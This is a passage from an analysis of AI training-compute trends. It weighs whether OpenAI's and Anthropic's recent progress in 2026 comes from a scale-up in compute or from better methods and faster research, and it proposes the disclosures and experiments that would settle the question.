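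The rival explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does a good part of it. The evidence for this is better at Anthropic than at OpenAI. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and if he is right, one would expect low training compute. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, METR had access to some of Anthropic's internal data and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration. METR was referring to the company's scores on the capability index, not its loss.

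Even there, something other than AI research assistants could be the cause. dprkay points out that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the biggest. dprkay also thinks METR's sentence may leave room for a single jump in compute with Mythos. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. Each company sped up once. OpenAI's scores on the capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

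This can't explain the fall in pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's models present the opposite puzzle, since their loss fell much faster in 2026 but their capability scores did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a suggestion from METR's researchers that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model could then be much better at predicting text without an equal gain on benchmarks that allow long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

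Both explanations are probably partly true. OpenAI's loss looks like a delayed scale-up combined with better methods, while Anthropic's recent progress owes more to methods. If OpenAI was catching up, the compute used in its training runs grew very quickly in 2026 and should now grow no faster than its supply of chips. If better methods account for most of the progress, the largest runs could stay well below the old trend line while models keep improving. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, according to 机器之心. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

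### Evidence that would settle it

Showing that the largest runs are still growing fourfold a year requires identifying only one model trained with about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, even if it performs poorly or is never released. Showing that growth has slowed is harder, because it requires a reliable compute total for the largest run at every leading company, including unreleased models. GPT-6 Astra is the only 2026 flagship with even a reported total. Google's Gemini 4 has none, and McCandlish's upper limit for "most" Claude models doesn't cover the largest.

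If the loss fell because OpenAI was catching up, the compute used to pretrain its models should rise steeply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of chips and research. The unreleased model of November 2026 shows no sign of that slowdown yet, but it is a single data point. If the loss fell because research has sped up, it should keep falling quickly among models trained with similar amounts of compute.

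The most useful disclosure would be the training compute of each model on the two published curves. Raschka has asked for OpenAI's chart with FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. The companies would need to report the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately and say which models share a pretrained base. Nesov suspects that both companies keep training the same base and releasing improved versions of it. If so, several points on a curve belong to one long training run.

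A chart of loss against compute would still combine the effects of better methods and better data. To separate them, a developer could take its methods and data from 2023 and from 2026, train small models with all four combinations on the same compute budgets, and test them on the same text. This would repeat Patel and Han's experiment using a company's private methods and data. At 10^22 FLOP per model, the top of the range Meta used to plan Llama 3.1 405B, each run would take about a hundred-thousandth of the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra.
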